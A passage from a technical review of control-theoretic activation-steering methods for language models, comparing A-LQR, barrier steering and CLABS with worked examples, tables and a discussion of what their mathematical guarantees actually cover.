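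In the models where A-LQR gained most over S-PID, it also lowered MMLU scores more than S-PID did. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, A-LQR raised truthfulness by 6 points more than S-PID and lowered the MMLU score by almost 4 points more. Part of A-LQR's advantage may just come from stronger steering, which S-PID might match at a higher setting. Comparing the two methods over a range of strengths, as was done for toxicity, could settle this.

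Skifstad and colleagues built the truthfulness vectors from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and tested the controllers on the open-ended version. Both versions contain the same questions, so the scores may overstate how well either controller works on new ones. The overlap affects S-PID and A-LQR equally, so it matters less when comparing them.

### Can a much smaller model plan the edits?

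A-LQR's matrices have a row and a column for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation. Nettasinghe and Joseph instead reduced their linear models of GPT-2 to 32 dimensions. The first dimension is the concept direction, and they chose the rest to include directions that an edit reaches as it passes through the layers. They held the activations of all earlier tokens fixed.

For each layer, the small model predicts the gain, which is the change in the final concept score per unit of push. The correlation across layers between the predicted gains and those measured by pushing the full network averaged 0.68 in the smallest GPT-2, 0.74 in the medium one and 0.997 in GPT-2-large.

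The agreement in GPT-2-large is impressive, but the test would miss two kinds of error. Correlation ignores overall scale, so predictions that were all exactly double the measured gains would still score 1. Each gain was also measured by pushing forwards and backwards by the same amount and dividing half the difference in effect by the size of the push. In the earlier two-variable system, a push of α changed the next x₂ by 2αx₁ + α². This measurement removes the α² term, which was the reason weak and strong pushes could have opposite effects.

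A second test used the gains to plan edits. If g lists the gains of all the layers, the smallest combined push that changes the score by Δ is

u = Δ g / (g · g)

For two layers with gains of 3 and 1 and a target of 10, the best pushes are 3 and 1. Their energy, the sum of their squares, is 10. Equal pushes of 2.5 have an energy of 12.5, and a push at the second layer alone has an energy of 100.

In GPT-2-large, the planned pushes reached the target with the least energy, or tied for the least, on every dataset. Pushing equally at all layers usually took two to five times as much, and pushing only at the last layer often took ten times as much. This is direct evidence that a linear model can improve steering across layers, because the pushes acted on the real network. However, Nettasinghe and Joseph found the overall strength by trial in the full network, so the experiment tests how to divide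 a push between layers, not how large to make it. They also measured the final concept score instead of the text.

*Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) applies this kind of linear control to models that generate video.

### Controllers that act while the model writes

Some controllers monitor the activation from token to token without fitting a linear model of how it changes. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to compute a safety score b(h) that is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. They take their training activations from complete answers and label every token in an unsafe answer "unsafe", including harmless opening words.

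When the score turns negative, the method changes the move u from the previous token's activation to the current one. It makes the smallest change that satisfies

∇b · u + α b ≥ 0

Here ∇b is the direction in which the safety score rises fastest, and α sets how quickly the activation must return to the safe region. For a single score, a formula gives the solution, which adds just enough of ∇b to the move to meet that requirement. In a simple example, the activation h is a single number, b = 10 − h and α = 0.5. If the previous and current activations are both 14, the score is −4, and the method moves the activation to 12. This raises the score to −2, which is still unsafe. With α = 1, the activation would go straight to the boundary at 10.

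This method needs no matrix A because it assumes that its edit alone determines how the activation moves. Tran and colleagues tested it on four model families against ten kinds of adversarial attack, and report that it made the attacks substantially less successful while preserving scores on MMLU and GSM8K. It also computed its edits 58 to 79 times as fast as SaP, an earlier method that uses linear boundaries and a numerical search. So a nonlinear boundary with a simple local correction can be a practical alternative to a linear model of the dynamics.

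Karnik and Bansal's method searches for an edit when it forecasts an offensive answer. It addresses generation steps more directly than A-LQR does, but Skifstad and colleagues object that such methods require compute-intensive training, large datasets and optimisation during generation.

### A linear model across tokens, but not a fitted one

CLABS, from *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), is the closest published method to a linear controller across generation steps. It keeps the steering vector and its strength fixed and decides which tokens to steer. At each token, it measures how well the activation at layer 16 aligns with the target. The probability of steering that token rises with the current error and with an average of roughly the last five errors.

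To show that this feedback is stable, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that the alignment score s follows

s(t+1) = φ s(t) + (1 − φ) s₀ + g m(t) + noise

Here s₀ is the average score without steering, and m is 1 for a steered token and 0 otherwise. The constant φ is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next token, and g is how much steering one token changes the next token's score. If the feedback settings are within certain limits, the average error settles at a constant value.

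Suppose φ = 0.5, g = 0.4, and the target is 1 above s₀. Steering half the tokens at random leaves an average error of 0.6. With the paper's feedback settings and the same starting probability of one half, the average error falls to about 0.31, and the controller steers about 87% of tokens. The error doesn't reach zero because the controller gives old errors less and less weight.

They assume this model instead of fitting it, and report no estimates of φ or g. One of their conditions for stability is that g, multiplied by the controller's response to the current error, must not exceed φ. In their experiments that response is 1, so the condition is simply g ≤ φ, but without estimates nobody can check it. (The condition is sufficient, so breaking it would not necessarily make the controller unstable.)

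The value of g is unlikely to be constant. CLABS reads the activation at layer 16 just before adding the vector, so an edit can affect the next reading only by changing the sampled token. If the token stays the same, the edit has no effect on that reading. The equation can therefore describe an average over many texts, as in the earlier belief example, but not the course of a single answer.

The feedback itself was useful. In Gemma-2-2B, Eshraghi and colleagues compared four ways to choose which half of the tokens to steer:

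| What determines the choice | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Recent errors | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

CLABS was twice as effective as random choice with the same number of edits, and it produced more fluent text. Perplexity without steering was 8.4. Most of the improvement came from using the current error, which requires no model of how alignment changes over time.

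Nobody seems to have published a controller that fits a linear or Koopman model across generation steps and uses it to plan edits. The transplantation experiment by Harrasse and colleagues used a fitted switching model but did not plan ahead. *Beyond Test-Time Memory* (2026) introduces a network layer that uses LQR to plan over future tokens. The layer's internal state evolves linearly by design, so it doesn't test whether an existing model's activations do. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) separate the dynamics across layers from those across generation steps, and describe learning the dynamics across generation steps under feedback as an open problem.

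### What do the guarantees cover?

Several of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but each guarantee concerns a quantity inside the model:

| Method | What it guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | The edited activation is within the probe's bounds | None on later dynamics |
| A-LQR | The feature score stays within a calculated error across the layers | Small deviations, and feedback on the whole deviation |
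| Barrier steering | The activation stays in the learned safe region | The controller determines how the activation moves |
| CLABS | The average alignment score settles | The assumed linear equation holds |

Whether controlling these quantities also controls behaviour depends on the probe or classifier. A barrier that misses some kind of harmful answer will allow it however well the controller works, and Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the learned score is right. Nosrati and colleagues similarly conclude that current interventions steer language models without guaranteeing control.

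Even an accurate feature score can correspond to very different amounts of behaviour. Skifstad and colleagues used A-LQR to steer stories towards football and church at once, with the same λ for both. At λ = 1, football appeared in 61% of the stories and church in 18%. At λ = 2.5, football appeared in 90% and church in 62%.
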